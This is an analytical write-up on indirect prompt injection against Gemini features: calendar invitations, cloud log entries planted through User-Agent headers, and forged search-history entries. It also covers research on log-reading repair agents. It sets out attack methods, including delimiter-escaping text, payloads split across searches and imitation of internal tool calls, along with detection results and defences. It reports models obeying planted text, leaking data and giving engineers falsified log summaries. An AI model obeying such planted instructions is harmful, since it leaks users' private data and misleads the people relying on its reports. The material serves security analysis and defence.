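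Asking the user to approve the new event could have stopped the leak. Google was already introducing confirmations for risky actions in June 2025, and its example was deleting a calendar event. Creating an event can also do lasting harm, even though the user can delete it later, because someone may already have read its contents. A confirmation would have to show the description as well as the title, since the title "free" does not indicate what the description contains.

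### Why the instructions looked ordinary

According to Miggo, the attack worked even though Google had already deployed a separate language model to detect malicious prompts. Miggo explains that the text resembled something a user might reasonably ask for. People do ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings or create an event with notes in it. The request was harmful because an attacker had written it and Gemini had access to the victim's private meetings when carrying it out.

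Miggo calls the text "syntactically innocuous" but "semantically harmful". It defines a syntactic attack as one with a recognisable pattern that a filter can search for, such as a fragment of database code or a script tag. A semantic attack uses normal wording, and its danger depends on meaning and context. David C likewise warns against filters that block known phrases.

Even so, the text was less ordinary than Miggo suggests. The meeting description contained instructions for an assistant to follow once it was asked a question. They named the function that creates events and specified the answer to give the user. Few real invitations include any of this, so a classifier that took into account that the text came from someone else's invitation would have had good reason to flag it. Miggo's explanation is most plausible if the classifier assessed the wording without considering its source.

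It is also possible that the classifier never checked the description. In a June 2025 post, Google said it was still rolling out its classifiers and gave emails and files as examples of what they covered. It mentioned calendar invitations as a place where attackers hide instructions, but did not say that the classifiers examined them. Miggo saw the attack succeed, but that cannot show whether the classifier approved the text or never received it.

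Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection without having to recognise an attack, and language models have no equivalent. Miggo's comparison with older attacks also leaves this out, describing traditional application security as largely a matter of spotting bad strings and giving SQL injection as an example. A filter that understands meaning may catch more attacks than one that matches strings, but it still has to recognise each attack.

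Miggo sells the kind of system it recommends, one that judges meaning and intent while an application runs. In March 2026, two months after the disclosure, Miggo Security (2026) announced runtime guardrails and a detection and response product for AI agents. Google confirmed the flaw, so the evidence for it does not depend on Miggo alone. The recommendation has less support, because Miggo reports no test of a runtime product against this attack. Miggo also suggests recording where data came from and limiting what the model may do, which would help regardless of who supplied those measures. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

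### Whether it was an authorization bypass

Miggo describes the attack as an indirect prompt injection that led to a "critical" bypass of authorization, the rules about who may read or change what. This is right about the result, because someone whom Calendar barred from reading private meetings could read a summary of them.

The attack could have succeeded without any of Calendar's permission checks failing. The user was entitled to read the private meetings and create an event, and Gemini did both on the user's behalf. The attacker then opened the new event, which the sharing settings allowed them to see. Developers can fix a more typical authorization bypass by adding a missing permission check or correcting a faulty one, but in this case there may have been no such fault to fix.

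David C offers a better term, "confused deputy", for a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should limit what the surrounding system can do.

David C likes a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it reads. Under this rule, Gemini could not have summarised the private meetings after reading the attacker's invitation. But most working calendars are full of other people's invitations, so Gemini would often be unable to see the user's private appointments and might say that a busy afternoon was free. A looser version would let Gemini read everything but require the user's approval before it wrote anything that other people could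 see. Users would have to approve more events, and some would do so without reading them.

### Dates and repair

SiliconANGLE covered the disclosure on 19 January 2026. Neither Miggo's post nor SecurityWeek's coverage includes the date when Miggo reported the flaw or the date when Google fixed it. The only clue is a request in the attack text for the meetings on Saturday 19 July. That date fell on a Saturday in 2025, so the researchers may have run the test around then, about six months before publication.

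According to Android Authority, Eliyahu told the news site BleepingComputer that the method worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach study. If the test took place in July 2025, some of those changes may have been only weeks old or not fully in place, which would make the result weaker evidence about Google's defences.

Google has not published what it changed in response to Miggo. In a later post, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, explains that Google can quickly change its rules on user confirmation and on which tools may follow one another, because these are configuration settings. Retraining a model takes longer. Google also reproduces publicly disclosed attacks and generates variants of them for training and testing. Gavish does not mention Miggo, so outsiders cannot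 tell whether Google blocked the new event, the attack text or both.

### A second attack on the same calendar

The attacks in both disclosures began with an invitation and a question about the user's schedule, but the 2025 invitation titles contained false markers imitating the end of Calendar's list of events. Miggo's text, published with some words omitted, shows no such markers and relies on sounding like the user. A test designed around the 2025 attacks could easily have missed it, as could a filter trained to spot the markers.

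The attacks also differed in how they extracted data. Nassi and colleagues had made Gemini delete calendar events, but they used the browser to steal data. Google later tested variations of their attack texts but did not say whether any put the text in the event description or sent the data to a new event.

A test record that lists only "the calendar" therefore omits most of what a tester needs to know. It needs to show which field held the injected text, how the tester worded it, and which routes for leaking data they watched. Testing the route Miggo described also requires a second account that can see event details but not those of private events. In the victim's account the new event only looks odd, so the tester has to check from the second account whether private information has leaked.

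## Instructions in cloud logs: Gemini Cloud Assist

An attacker can plant text in server logs more easily than in someone's calendar, which requires the person's email address and may require getting past a setting that keeps out invitations from strangers. Anyone who can send a request to a public website can usually add text to its logs. Tenable found that Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud engineers, would follow instructions planted there.

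Gemini Cloud Assist summarises logs and helps engineers troubleshoot the systems they run on Google Cloud. Tenable reported the flaw to Google on 19 December 2024, about two months before Nassi and colleagues reported theirs. On 5 March 2025 Google said it had fixed it, and two weeks later Tenable published an advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025). In September 2025 Tenable published a fuller account that also covered two flaws involving Gemini's use of search history and its browsing tool.

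### How a stranger can write to a log

A log is a running record of what a computer system does. In Google Cloud, each entry contains at least a time, the resource that produced it, the name of the log and a payload, which holds the content. An entry might describe the creation of a virtual machine or a visit to a web page.

An entry about a web visit can also include a standard set of fields, listed in Google Cloud's reference page *LogEntry*. The server fills in some of them, such as the status code and its response time. The visitor's software supplies others, including the web address it requested and the User-Agent, a line of text in which a browser describes itself, typically with its name, version and operating system. Engineers keep this line because it can help them find out whether a fault affects only one browser, or whether thousands of failed requests came from the same program.

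The server does not normally check that the description is true. Anyone can write a few lines of code that send a paragraph of English as the User-Agent, and the server will copy it into the log. The attacker doesn't need an account, or even a successful request. Tenable notes that a service only has to be reachable over the network, even if its access rules would block the attacker from using it. It names ten such Google Cloud services, including Cloud Storage and the load balancers that distribute traffic between servers. An attacker could send the same text to every one they could find and hope that an engineer at one of the companies running them asks Gemini about the log entry.

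### From a web request to a summary

Tenable's researchers were evaluating Gemini's log summaries when they noticed that it used the raw entries as well as metadata. To test whether Gemini would also follow instructions in the entries, they set up a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs when a request arrives, as the victim's service. They sent it a request with attack text in the User-Agent header, and the text appeared in the log. Then, acting as the victim, they opened the page where engineers browse logs and asked Gemini about the entry. Gemini's summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link.

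The researchers had written the User-Agent so that part of it seemed to lie outside the log entry. Gemini received the entry as structured text, in which each field has a name and a value, quotation marks enclose the value, and curly brackets enclose the fields. The researchers' text started with the punctuation that would end the User-Agent value and close the brackets around it, so the words that followed looked like part of the request to Gemini. The false markers in the 2025 calendar titles, which imitated the end of a list of events, served the same purpose.

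Ordinary software can guard against this by escaping, or adding a character that identifies a quotation mark as part of the value. A program that reads the entry by fixed rules will then never treat that quotation mark as the end of the field. A language model does not apply such rules, so escaping might make the trick less effective without ruling it out.

The trick may not have been necessary either, since Tenable does not report trying the attack without it. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a September 2025 post from the security company LevelBlue, a consultant simply added an instruction to the end of a normal browser description, and the model followed it.

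An engineer could trigger the Cloud Assist attack in two ways. The first was to select the attacker's log entry and press a button labelled "Explain this log entry". The engineer would have to pick that entry from what may be thousands, but engineers tend to look at odd entries, and an attacker can make an entry look odd. The second was to ask a question that made Gemini search the logs itself, such as what the latest function run was or why an app was failing for some users. The engineer might do this without ever having seen the attacker's entry, and the attacker could cause the errors that prompted the question.

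The interface also helped conceal the attack by shortening the displayed prompt. To see the full entry with the planted text, the engineer had to open a panel called "Additional prompt details". Few people would have had a reason to do so, since people ask for a summary to avoid reading the entry.

### The phishing link and the larger claim

Tenable's video of the attack ends with the attacker obtaining the mock victim's credentials. It shows that Gemini would present an attacker's link as part of its own answer. The researchers played both attacker and victim, so the video is not evidence of how many real engineers would have followed the link.

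Tenable also describes a more damaging attack, in which the planted text would tell Gemini to list all of a company's public cloud assets or look for mistakes in its access rules. Gemini would then put the results into a link, and the attacker would receive them when the engineer clicked it. Tenable says this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query assets, but it does not report having done it. The title of the September post says that all three flaws allowed the theft of private data, but for Cloud Assist the evidence supports only phishing. Tenable's advisory rates the risk as medium.

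The larger attack's chance of working probably depended on whether the engineer pressed the button or asked Gemini an open question. According to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*, the button sends Gemini only the text of the chosen entry, and the answer includes nothing from other entries or resources. If this was already true in 2024, pressing the button could not by itself have exposed a list of assets. The planted text might still have stayed in the conversation until the engineer asked something else, as in the smart-home attacks. An open question gave the attacker a better chance, because Gemini was already using tools to look for logs when it came across the text. Tenable would still have had to show that Gemini would go on to query assets nobody had asked about.

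### What the repair left in place

Google stopped making links in log summaries clickable. The summaries now show the address beside the link text, so engineers can see where a link leads and have to copy the address to go there. This makes both the phishing attack and the theft of asset data harder, since both relied on a click.

Strangers can still write to the logs that engineers ask Gemini about. Tenable describes no change to how Gemini processes log entries, so planted text may still be able to alter its summaries.

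A false summary can help an attacker even if it contains no link. In LevelBlue's experiments, planted text told a model to report a different source address for a request and not to mention the change. The model complied, which in a real investigation could have led an analyst to the wrong computer. A second model did the same when the instruction was in the username of a failed server login.

LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, a follow-up from 2026, moved the instruction to a record of a failed Windows login. Windows recorded 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field, although the consultant had read that usernames were limited to 20. The model then attributed the failed login to an unrelated payroll computer. Microsoft decided the issue did not need immediate servicing.

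LevelBlue does not name the models it used and shows only one reply per test. It also ran the tests on simple assistants it had built itself, each with a one-line description of its job, so the results don't establish that Cloud Assist would have behaved the same way after the fix. They do show why blocking links is not enough for an assistant whose main job is to describe events.

It is also unclear how much of Cloud Assist the fix covers. Google told Tenable that it applied to all log summarisation responses, which may or may not include answers to open-ended troubleshooting questions. Google Cloud also offers an "Investigate" button on log entries of severity "Warning" or higher from supported resources. An outsider who can cause errors may be able to produce such entries, depending on how the service rates their severity. Google may have protected these features in ways it hasn't described.

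### Was it a new class of attack?

Tenable calls the flaw "a new attack class in the cloud and in general". In *Read Between The Logs*, a conference talk abstract from three months earlier, Liv Matan (2025), who found the flaw, made the slightly narrower claim that it was a new attack class in the cloud. Matan had also examined Azure Copilot, Microsoft's equivalent, and concluded that it did not yet seem mature enough to be susceptible.

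The attack relied mainly on two known weaknesses. The first is log injection, in which software records an outsider's text without cleaning or encoding it. Attackers have used it to forge entries or cut them short, usually to hide an intrusion or mislead investigators. Tenable's use of punctuation to escape from a field is an example. The second is a model's tendency to obey instructions in material it retrieves, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023.

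Researchers had also manipulated automated defenders through telemetry, the data a system records about itself. It consists of logs, measurements such as processor use, and traces that follow a request from one service to the next. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites two such studies, by Molina-Markham and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues. Both concerned network-defence agents trained by reinforcement learning. They assumed an attacker who had already partly compromised the system, whereas Tenable's attacker needed only a web request.

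Calling this a "new attack class" is therefore too strong, at least outside the cloud. Tenable combined two known techniques and showed that an attacker with no access could use the combination against a commercial product. Its advisory came out in March 2025, five months before the first version of the paper by Pasquini and colleagues. Previously, a forged log entry could deceive a person or confuse a program that processed logs. Now it can influence an assistant that the person trusts to interpret the log, and in some companies the assistant can also make repairs.

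### Agents that diagnose and repair

Pasquini and colleagues studied these repair assistants, known as AIOps agents after the industry's term for using AI to run computer systems. When an alert goes off, an AIOps agent reads the telemetry, diagnoses the problem, and proposes or carries out a repair. The researchers wanted to know whether an outsider with no account and no knowledge of the system could choose the repair.

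Their automated tool, AIOpsDoom, works in four stages:

1. It explores the public parts of an application and identifies software that the application uses.
2. It sends many faulty requests with attack text in every field it can change, because applications tend to record the input that caused an error.
3. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent. In the tests, the threshold was more than 100 web errors in 60 seconds.
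4. The agent reads the logs, finds the attack text and adopts the repair it describes.

The attack text contains a false explanation for the errors and a harmful repair that would seem to fix them, rather than an instruction to abandon the task. In one example, the attacker blamed the errors on an outdated web server and recommended upgrading it from a software source that the attacker controlled. The agent accepted this and added the server's exact version, which it had looked up itself. That correct detail would have made the false diagnosis more believable to an engineer reviewing the recommendation.

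The researchers tested three sample applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs: installing software from a malicious source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and report an average success rate of 90%. (Their breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make it 89%.) The attacks succeeded less often against the newer model, GPT-4.1 (84%), than against GPT-4o (96%).

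The success rate also depended on which field carried the text. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on a social network, where a single run of the tool sent 120 requests and left attack text in 29 pieces of telemetry. The rate was 82% on a hotel booking application, where the attacker could write only to traces that recorded web addresses, and encoding those addresses garbled the text.

When the researchers replaced their false diagnoses with ten standard prompt injections, such as those collected from public websites, every attempt failed. The agent identified the text as malicious in about 54% of these runs and ignored it in most of the others. This comparison used the application, model and agent design that had been easiest to attack, so the wording mattered. The false diagnoses also got past three prompt injection detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

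Two features of the experiment probably favoured the attacker. First, a trial counted as a success if another model judged that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, even though an engineer could still have rejected it. Second, the applications had no real fault, so the only errors were the attacker's and there was no true explanation to compete with the planted one. An agent investigating a real failure might find better evidence, though an attacker can choose a time when nothing else is failing.

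### Replacing what outsiders wrote

The same researchers propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes all text outsiders could have written, without trying to recognise which of it is malicious.

Before deploying the agent, the defender runs the attack tool's crawler and request generator with a harmless unique string as the planted text. Outsiders can write to any part of the telemetry where the string appears. A language model then drafts a template for each type of entry, marking the part that came from outside. Once the agent is running, the software replaces that part with a neutral label, such as "User#12" for a username. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent could still notice that every failed request came from one browser, though not which one. Engineers can still consult the original log.

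None of the original attacks succeeded with this defence in place, and the researchers report that it did not noticeably reduce the agents' ability to solve problems. However, the defender found the vulnerable fields with the same tool the attacker used to reach them, which makes the success against attacks less impressive. An attacker who discovered a field the tool had missed could still get text past the defence. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code. They also recommend checking the templates by hand, since a model wrote them, and warn that some telemetry may have too little structure for a template to match.

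In Cloud Assist, this approach would have removed Tenable's text before it reached Gemini, however the text was worded. It would also have removed some useful detail. For example, an engineer who asks why an app fails for certain users may need Gemini to use information about their browsers. A general assistant would also need templates for every customer's applications, which is much more work than preparing them for one.

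### Tests of log-reading assistants in 2026

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) generated artificial security logs and appended attack text to the entries that recorded attacks. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Summarising is the task that Cloud Assist performs. The table gives the share of 120 malicious entries for which the attack text succeeded when the model had no special protection.

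| Planted text | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| A false claim to be a security administrator | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| An imitation of the end of the log, followed by a harmless verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| An instruction made to look like encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Imitating the end of the log, which is close to what Tenable did, was by far the most effective way to corrupt a summary. Summaries that left out the attack or played it down counted as corrupted. The model almost never explicitly called the entry harmless, so a monitor that looked only for that word would have missed the problem. Imitating encoded text, which serves as a rough control, had a 0% success rate, which suggests that the model did not omit attacks from its summaries without some prompting.

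Pandey and Bhujang also tried three defences. Labelling the fields as untrusted data reduced the success of the imitation from 96% to 75%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases lowered it to 27%, while restricting the model to preset answer formats, without the filter, left it at 38%. They used one small, older model and no real logs, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The difference between tasks is more informative, because a summary can mislead in many more ways than a choice between labels.

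A flaw in another commercial product, Grafana, became public in April 2026. Grafana is an open-source program for displaying data about computer systems, and Noma Security found that planted text could make its AI features send private data to an outside server. SecurityWeek reported that the attack began when a user interacted with a log entry, but also that the leak happened without user interaction. This probably means that the user had to open or ask about the entry but did not have to approve anything. Grafana fixed the flaw before Noma published the details, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

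*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave models more power by providing tools for running commands. Shah, an independent researcher, placed 32 attack texts and 10 harmless ones in realistic logs and error reports on Amazon's cloud. Many of the attack texts imitated official repair instructions, with invented document numbers. Eight models then investigated the logs and reports, and the test software intercepted their commands so that none ran.

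When Shah told the models that they could investigate and fix problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the planted command in 53.8% of trials. Rates across the models ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In one case, Gemini recognised part of a command as suspicious, removed that part and ran the rest. Llama's rate partly reflects a general tendency to issue dangerous commands, which it also did in 44% of trials with harmless logs. Telling the models only to report their findings cut Gemini's rate to 1.9% and Llama's to 30%.

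Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of trials. Despite its 0% result, in 19% of trials it issued some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. The software sorted commands by matching patterns, a method Shah had not validated, so some of these commands may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

Google and Microsoft sell filters meant to detect prompt injection. Google's Model Armor caught none of the 32 attack texts and Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one, although both detected the same texts without the surrounding log. Shah attributes this to the log's timestamps, service names and error messages, which make a planted command look routine. Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that such bypasses were outside the scope of its reward programme. The test did not involve Cloud Assist, and Google has not said whether Cloud Assist uses Model Armor.

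Shah recommends giving agents only the tools they need, checking each proposed command against a fixed policy and requiring a person to approve any change to the system. An agent that can only read logs cannot install software or alter access rules, even if a stranger has written instructions in the logs. It can still give an engineer a false account of what happened, which may lead the engineer to make a harmful change.

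## Instructions in search history: Gemini's personalized search

Anyone on the internet could write to a company's logs by sending its server a request, but an attacker could add to a person's search history only through that person's own browser. Tenable found that a web page could make a visitor's browser send searches, and that Gemini would follow instructions in them. It reported this flaw to Google on 4 April 2025, and on 16 April it reported a second one in the tool Gemini uses to open web pages. Google has fixed both. Search history is now one of many kinds of personal data that Gemini can read.

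### How past searches became model input

On 13 March 2025, three weeks before Tenable's first report, Google launched an experimental version of Gemini that tailored its answers to a user's past searches. *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025) explained that users chose "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu and gave Gemini permission to connect to their search history. They also needed to have Web & App Activity, the account setting under which Google saved searches, switched on. Gemini then assessed each prompt and used the history if it seemed helpful, for example when someone asked where to go on holiday. Google did not offer the feature to under-18s, to work or education accounts, or in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

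When Android Authority tried the feature, Gemini gave the publication an overview of its own searches about Gemini from the previous two months. Text that an attacker planted in a user's history through a single web page visit could therefore have remained available to Gemini for weeks.

A search history looks more trustworthy than an inbox because people assume they typed everything in it themselves, whereas emails and meeting invitations come from others. Tenable's advisory *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) says the model "over-trusts" this history and could not tell genuine searches from injected ones.

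That explains only part of the problem, because even a genuine search is not a request to Gemini. Someone who searched for ways to delete all their email last month has not asked Gemini to delete it today. If Gemini had treated past searches only as information about the user's interests, the attack would have failed no matter who had written them, but a language model cannot reliably separate information from instructions.

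### How a web page writes to a visitor's history

A Google search is a web address with the search terms in it, and any web page can send a visitor's browser to an address. Tenable's attack used this in five steps:

1. The victim, who is signed in to Google, opens the attacker's page.
2. A script on the page starts to take the browser to a Google results page for a search containing attack text.
3. Google receives the request from the victim's browser and saves the search in the victim's history.
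4. The script interrupts the move before the results page loads, so the victim stays on the attacker's page.
5. The script does the same with another search.

The script had to let the navigation run long enough for Google to record the search, but interrupt it before the browser left the attacker's page and showed the victim the strange search.

Citron's description and Tenable's advisory indicate that Gemini read the search history in the user's Google account, which is separate from the browser's list of visited pages. A victim who cleared only the browser's list could therefore have left the planted searches in place. Tenable's blog post and Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* instead call the record the victim's "Chrome search history".

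The method closely resembles cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, which treats it as the visitor's own. Classic targets are forms that change a password or transfer money, which websites commonly protect with a secret value that an outside page cannot obtain. Google can't easily do the same for searches, because links to search results need to work from anywhere. It could still show the results without saving the search, or mark the search as coming from another site.

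Researchers used request forgery to write to people's histories long before Gemini existed. In 2013, *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues) showed that a web page could alter the personalized content its visitors later saw on YouTube, Google and Amazon. For each YouTube video the attacker had chosen, the page made the visitor's browser send one request indicating that the visitor had started watching and another indicating that they had watched for a long time. YouTube then recommended related videos that the attacker wanted to promote.

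The researchers tested this on new YouTube accounts, using 100 popular channels. For every channel, the suggestions beside each of the 114 videos they opened included at least one of the promoted videos. New accounts were easy to manipulate because they had no real viewing history to outweigh the false one.

Xing and colleagues argued that browsers could not stop such attacks, and that only the personalized service could decide which activity to trust. Browsers are designed to keep websites from interfering with one another, but personalized services use people's activity on other sites. Google, for example, recorded searches that people entered on other companies' pages.

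In 2013, an attacker who could write to someone's history could change which videos, products or search results that person saw. The attacker also had to work out how the recommendation system weighed past activity. With Gemini, the attacker could write instructions to the assistant in English, and Gemini had access to private information that the attacker wanted.

### What Tenable had to learn about the product

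The researchers still had to learn how Google recorded searches and how Gemini read them. They found that Google recorded a search in the history only if the whole browser tab started to move to the results page. Loading the results in a frame inside the attacker's page would have been easier to hide, but it did not work. Tenable does not explain why, but the reason may be that browsers often withhold a site's cookies when another site loads it in a frame. Without those cookies, Google would not know whose search it was.

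Gemini also failed to process searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so the researchers split the attack text over several searches. In the published example, they used one search to address Gemini and tell it to follow instructions. Another defined a placeholder for the user's saved information, meaning the facts the user had asked Gemini to remember. In the last, they told Gemini to respond to a greeting with a link containing the placeholder.

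The example script picked these pieces at random, so they could enter the history in any order and with repeats. Gemini had to combine them from separate past searches. A filter that examined each search separately would have had less evidence of an attack than one examining a calendar description, where the attack text can be one continuous passage.

Tenable reports that the attack became "much more reliable" when the researchers added many searches. A few planted searches might be lost in the large history of someone who uses Google all day. Repeating the pieces presumably also made it more likely that Gemini would receive all of them together. Tenable gives no success rates, so it is unclear how many searches an attacker needed or how often the attack failed. Adding more searches also made the attack easier to spot for anyone who looked at their history.

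A tester who knew only that Gemini read search history could easily have missed the flaw, because a single long search, or one loaded in a frame, would have had no effect.

Google said that Gemini would use search history only when its model determined that doing so would be helpful. A greeting hardly calls for a review of past searches, yet a screenshot in Tenable's advisory shows Gemini answering "Hello" with the attacker's link. An earlier message in the conversation may have brought the history into the context. Otherwise, Gemini either read the history before determining whether it would be helpful, or determined that it would be. In any of these cases, Google's promise of selective use did not protect the user.

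### A link carrying saved information

Gemini replaced the placeholder in the link with the user's saved information, which became part of a web address on the attacker's server. If the victim clicked the link, the server recorded the information, as in the calendar attack that stole meeting titles.

Saved information might include a name, preferences, past tasks or a location. The harm from the theft would therefore depend on what the user had told Gemini to remember. Tenable's advisory rates the risk as medium.

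Google had already made this kind of theft harder. Tenable noticed that, besides blocking outside images, Gemini redirected links through a google.com address, cut off some suspicious replies, and sometimes refused to answer when it detected an injection. These defences did not keep the link out of Gemini's reply, but the attacker still had to get the user to click it. An unexplained link in response to a greeting is odd, though it would have come from an assistant the user already trusted.

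### The browsing tool as an exit

The second flaw Tenable found did not require the user to click anything. Gemini has a browsing tool that opens a web page and summarises it. The researchers wanted to know whether Gemini would open a page on their server if the address contained the user's private data. If it did, the request would send them the data, whatever was on the page.

The researchers first told Gemini to send the user's saved information to an outside website, but this failed because Gemini treated the instruction as suspicious. They then looked at "Show thinking", a display of the model's reasoning that users could open. There they found the form of Gemini's internal call to the browsing tool, including how it specified the address and what to do with the page.

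The researchers wrote a new prompt in the same form. It told Gemini to take note of the saved information, call the browsing tool with a placeholder in the address, and fill in the placeholder. The task appeared to be only to summarise a web page. Gemini made the request, and the researchers' server received the mock victim's data. Tenable's advisory on this flaw, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, rates the risk as high and says that Gemini did not ask for confirmation or sufficiently check where the request was going.

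The second prompt may have worked because it copied the form of the internal call, but it also dropped the open request for Gemini to send data and made noticing the saved information a separate step, which Tenable calls crucial. The researchers do not report testing these changes separately.

Citron had presented the visible reasoning as a benefit of personalization because it showed users whether an answer drew on their saved information, past chats or search history. A user could in principle have noticed from it that a strange answer came from an old search. Hiding the reasoning would have made the internal call harder to learn, but the browsing tool would still have accepted an attacker's address.

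This attack made the request through Gemini's own tool, whereas the attack by Nassi and colleagues opened an address in the phone's browser. Gemini's checks on links and images did not apply because they covered only what appeared in the reply.

### Which combinations Tenable demonstrated

Tenable demonstrated two ways to steal a user's saved information. In the first, searches planted in the user's history led Gemini to offer a link containing the information. A video shows this attack from the malicious website to the theft of a mock victim's data. In the second, a test prompt made Gemini send the information through its browsing tool. Tenable also filmed this, with the reasoning display open so that viewers could follow it.

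The most dangerous attack would have used planted searches to make Gemini call the browsing tool. The victim would have had to visit a web page and later talk to Gemini, but not click a suspicious link. Tenable says that the browsing flaw, combined with a successful injection, gave it "a reliable attack path from infiltration to exfiltration". However, its detailed account does not describe a test that injected instructions through search history and used the browsing tool to exfiltrate data.

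This combination may well have worked, but there were possible obstacles. Gemini limited the length of searches and the characters allowed in them, which could have interfered with imitating an internal call. Search history was also available only to the personalization model, and Tenable does not say whether that model could use the browsing tool. Tenable also does not report using the browsing tool to extract data after an injection through cloud logs.

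### What Google repaired

Google fixed the browsing flaw on 18 June 2025, 63 days after the report, and the researchers confirmed the next day that they could no longer reproduce the attack. According to Tenable, Google now prevents indirect prompt injections from sending data out through the browsing tool. Google has not said how it does this, for example whether it restricts the addresses that Gemini may open or checks them for private data.

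The search-history flaw took longer to address. Google paid a reward within a week of the report but asked Tenable more than once to delay publication, and on 10 July it was still working on a fix. Tenable published its advisory on 25 July, 112 days after reporting the flaw. By then Google had rolled back the vulnerable model and was still hardening the related personalization features. In the advisory, Tenable does not mention a retest like the one for the browsing flaw.

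Rolling back to an earlier model may have stopped the attack either by removing a flaw in how the newer model had learned to treat search history or by cutting off access to that history. Android Authority reported that only the personalization model had access to search history, so withdrawing that model would have stopped the attack even if the earlier model was just as likely to follow instructions in a search.

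This second explanation is plausible because Google had launched the feature only three weeks before Tenable's report and may have had no safer version to restore. But Google kept working on personalization, which suggests it did not abandon the idea. Tenable's brief description of the rollback fits either explanation.

Both fixes changed what happened when Gemini read the history. Tenable describes no change to how Google Search records searches started by other websites. If web pages can still add searches, the protection depends on every model that later reads the history, and Google would need to repeat the test for each new model it connected.

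### What Gemini reads in late 2026

Google brought search history back in January 2026 as part of Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects Gemini to a user's data in other Google services. Android Authority's *Personal Intelligence just supercharged Gemini. Here’s how to use it right now* (2026) lists search history among the feature's sources, along with Gmail and YouTube activity. At first, Personal Intelligence was open only to adults in the US who paid for a Google AI plan and used Gemini in English, according to a Google help page from March 2026. The 2025 experiment had been available without a subscription in most countries. In March, Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* announced an expansion in the US across the Gemini app, Gemini in the Chrome browser and AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search.

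Google often focuses on whether it trains models on such data. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that the photos and emails in one example did not directly train the model, which referred to them only to produce its reply. That distinction matters for privacy but does not prevent prompt injection.

Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, a help page current in November 2026, lists the services that eligible users can connect:

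- Search services: Search, including AI Mode and the Discover feed, as well as Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. The location record called Timeline is excluded.
- YouTube: saved activity such as viewing history.
- Google Workspace: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Chat, Meet and several other services.
- Google Photos: photos and videos, and what Google infers from them about places and relationships.
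- Contacts: names and details from the Google account and the signed-in device.
- Google Wallet: payment methods, saved items and information from linked financial accounts.

The page adds that Gemini will have access to new data in these apps as it arrives. This is useful to someone who wants an answer based on this morning's email, but it also means that giving permission once covers text written later.

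Gemini also receives information outside these connections, including past chats, saved instructions, call and message logs, and the contents of the user's screen, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying questions and answers. Gemini uses a general location by default and a precise one with permission. In Chrome, it reads the current tab and any others the user shares, and can collect web addresses from the browsing history when the user asks it to find a page they visited. Google warns that some of the page content Gemini uses "might not be visible to you".

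Users no longer have to choose a special model to bring in search history, as they did in the 2025 experiment. According to Google's March help page, Personal Intelligence is on by default in each new chat for people who have opted in. One of the page's suggested questions, "What did I search for last month?", would be well suited to triggering planted searches. A successful attacker might also find more than saved information, because the assistant may have access to email, photos and payment details. Whether such an attack could still succeed depends on the defences Google has added since.

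Google is still expanding the range of data that AI Mode can access. *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) reported on 23 November that AI Mode had gained access to Wallet and would connect to Drive and the Gemini app within weeks.

### What users can switch off

Google is also gradually replacing Web & App Activity with two new settings for searches, according to its *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. One controls whether Google saves searches, and the other controls whether Search uses saved information to personalize its results and AI answers. An email to users about the change, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, dates from around June 2026. The new history setting is on by default for anyone who had Web & App Activity on, and the history can include AI-generated answers, images and recordings as well as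 searches.

Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* adds that switching off recommendations does not delete the history or affect other Google services. The main controls therefore do different things:

| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect Search services from Gemini | Stops Gemini using saved searches | Details that Gemini has already repeated in past chats |
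| Turn off Search Services History | Stops Google saving new searches | Older searches, unless the user deletes them too |
| Turn off Personalized Recommendations | Stops Search tailoring its results and AI answers to past activity | Recent searches, which Search still uses as context |
| Turn off Personal Intelligence in one chat | Stops Gemini using connected apps, past chats and saved instructions there | Anything already in that chat |

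The last control comes from the March help page. Google also offers temporary chats, which it keeps for 72 hours and does not use to personalize later conversations. This keeps the chat out of Gemini's memory but does not necessarily keep old searches out of the chat. For some actions, users can choose whether Gemini must ask permission each time, once per chat or never.

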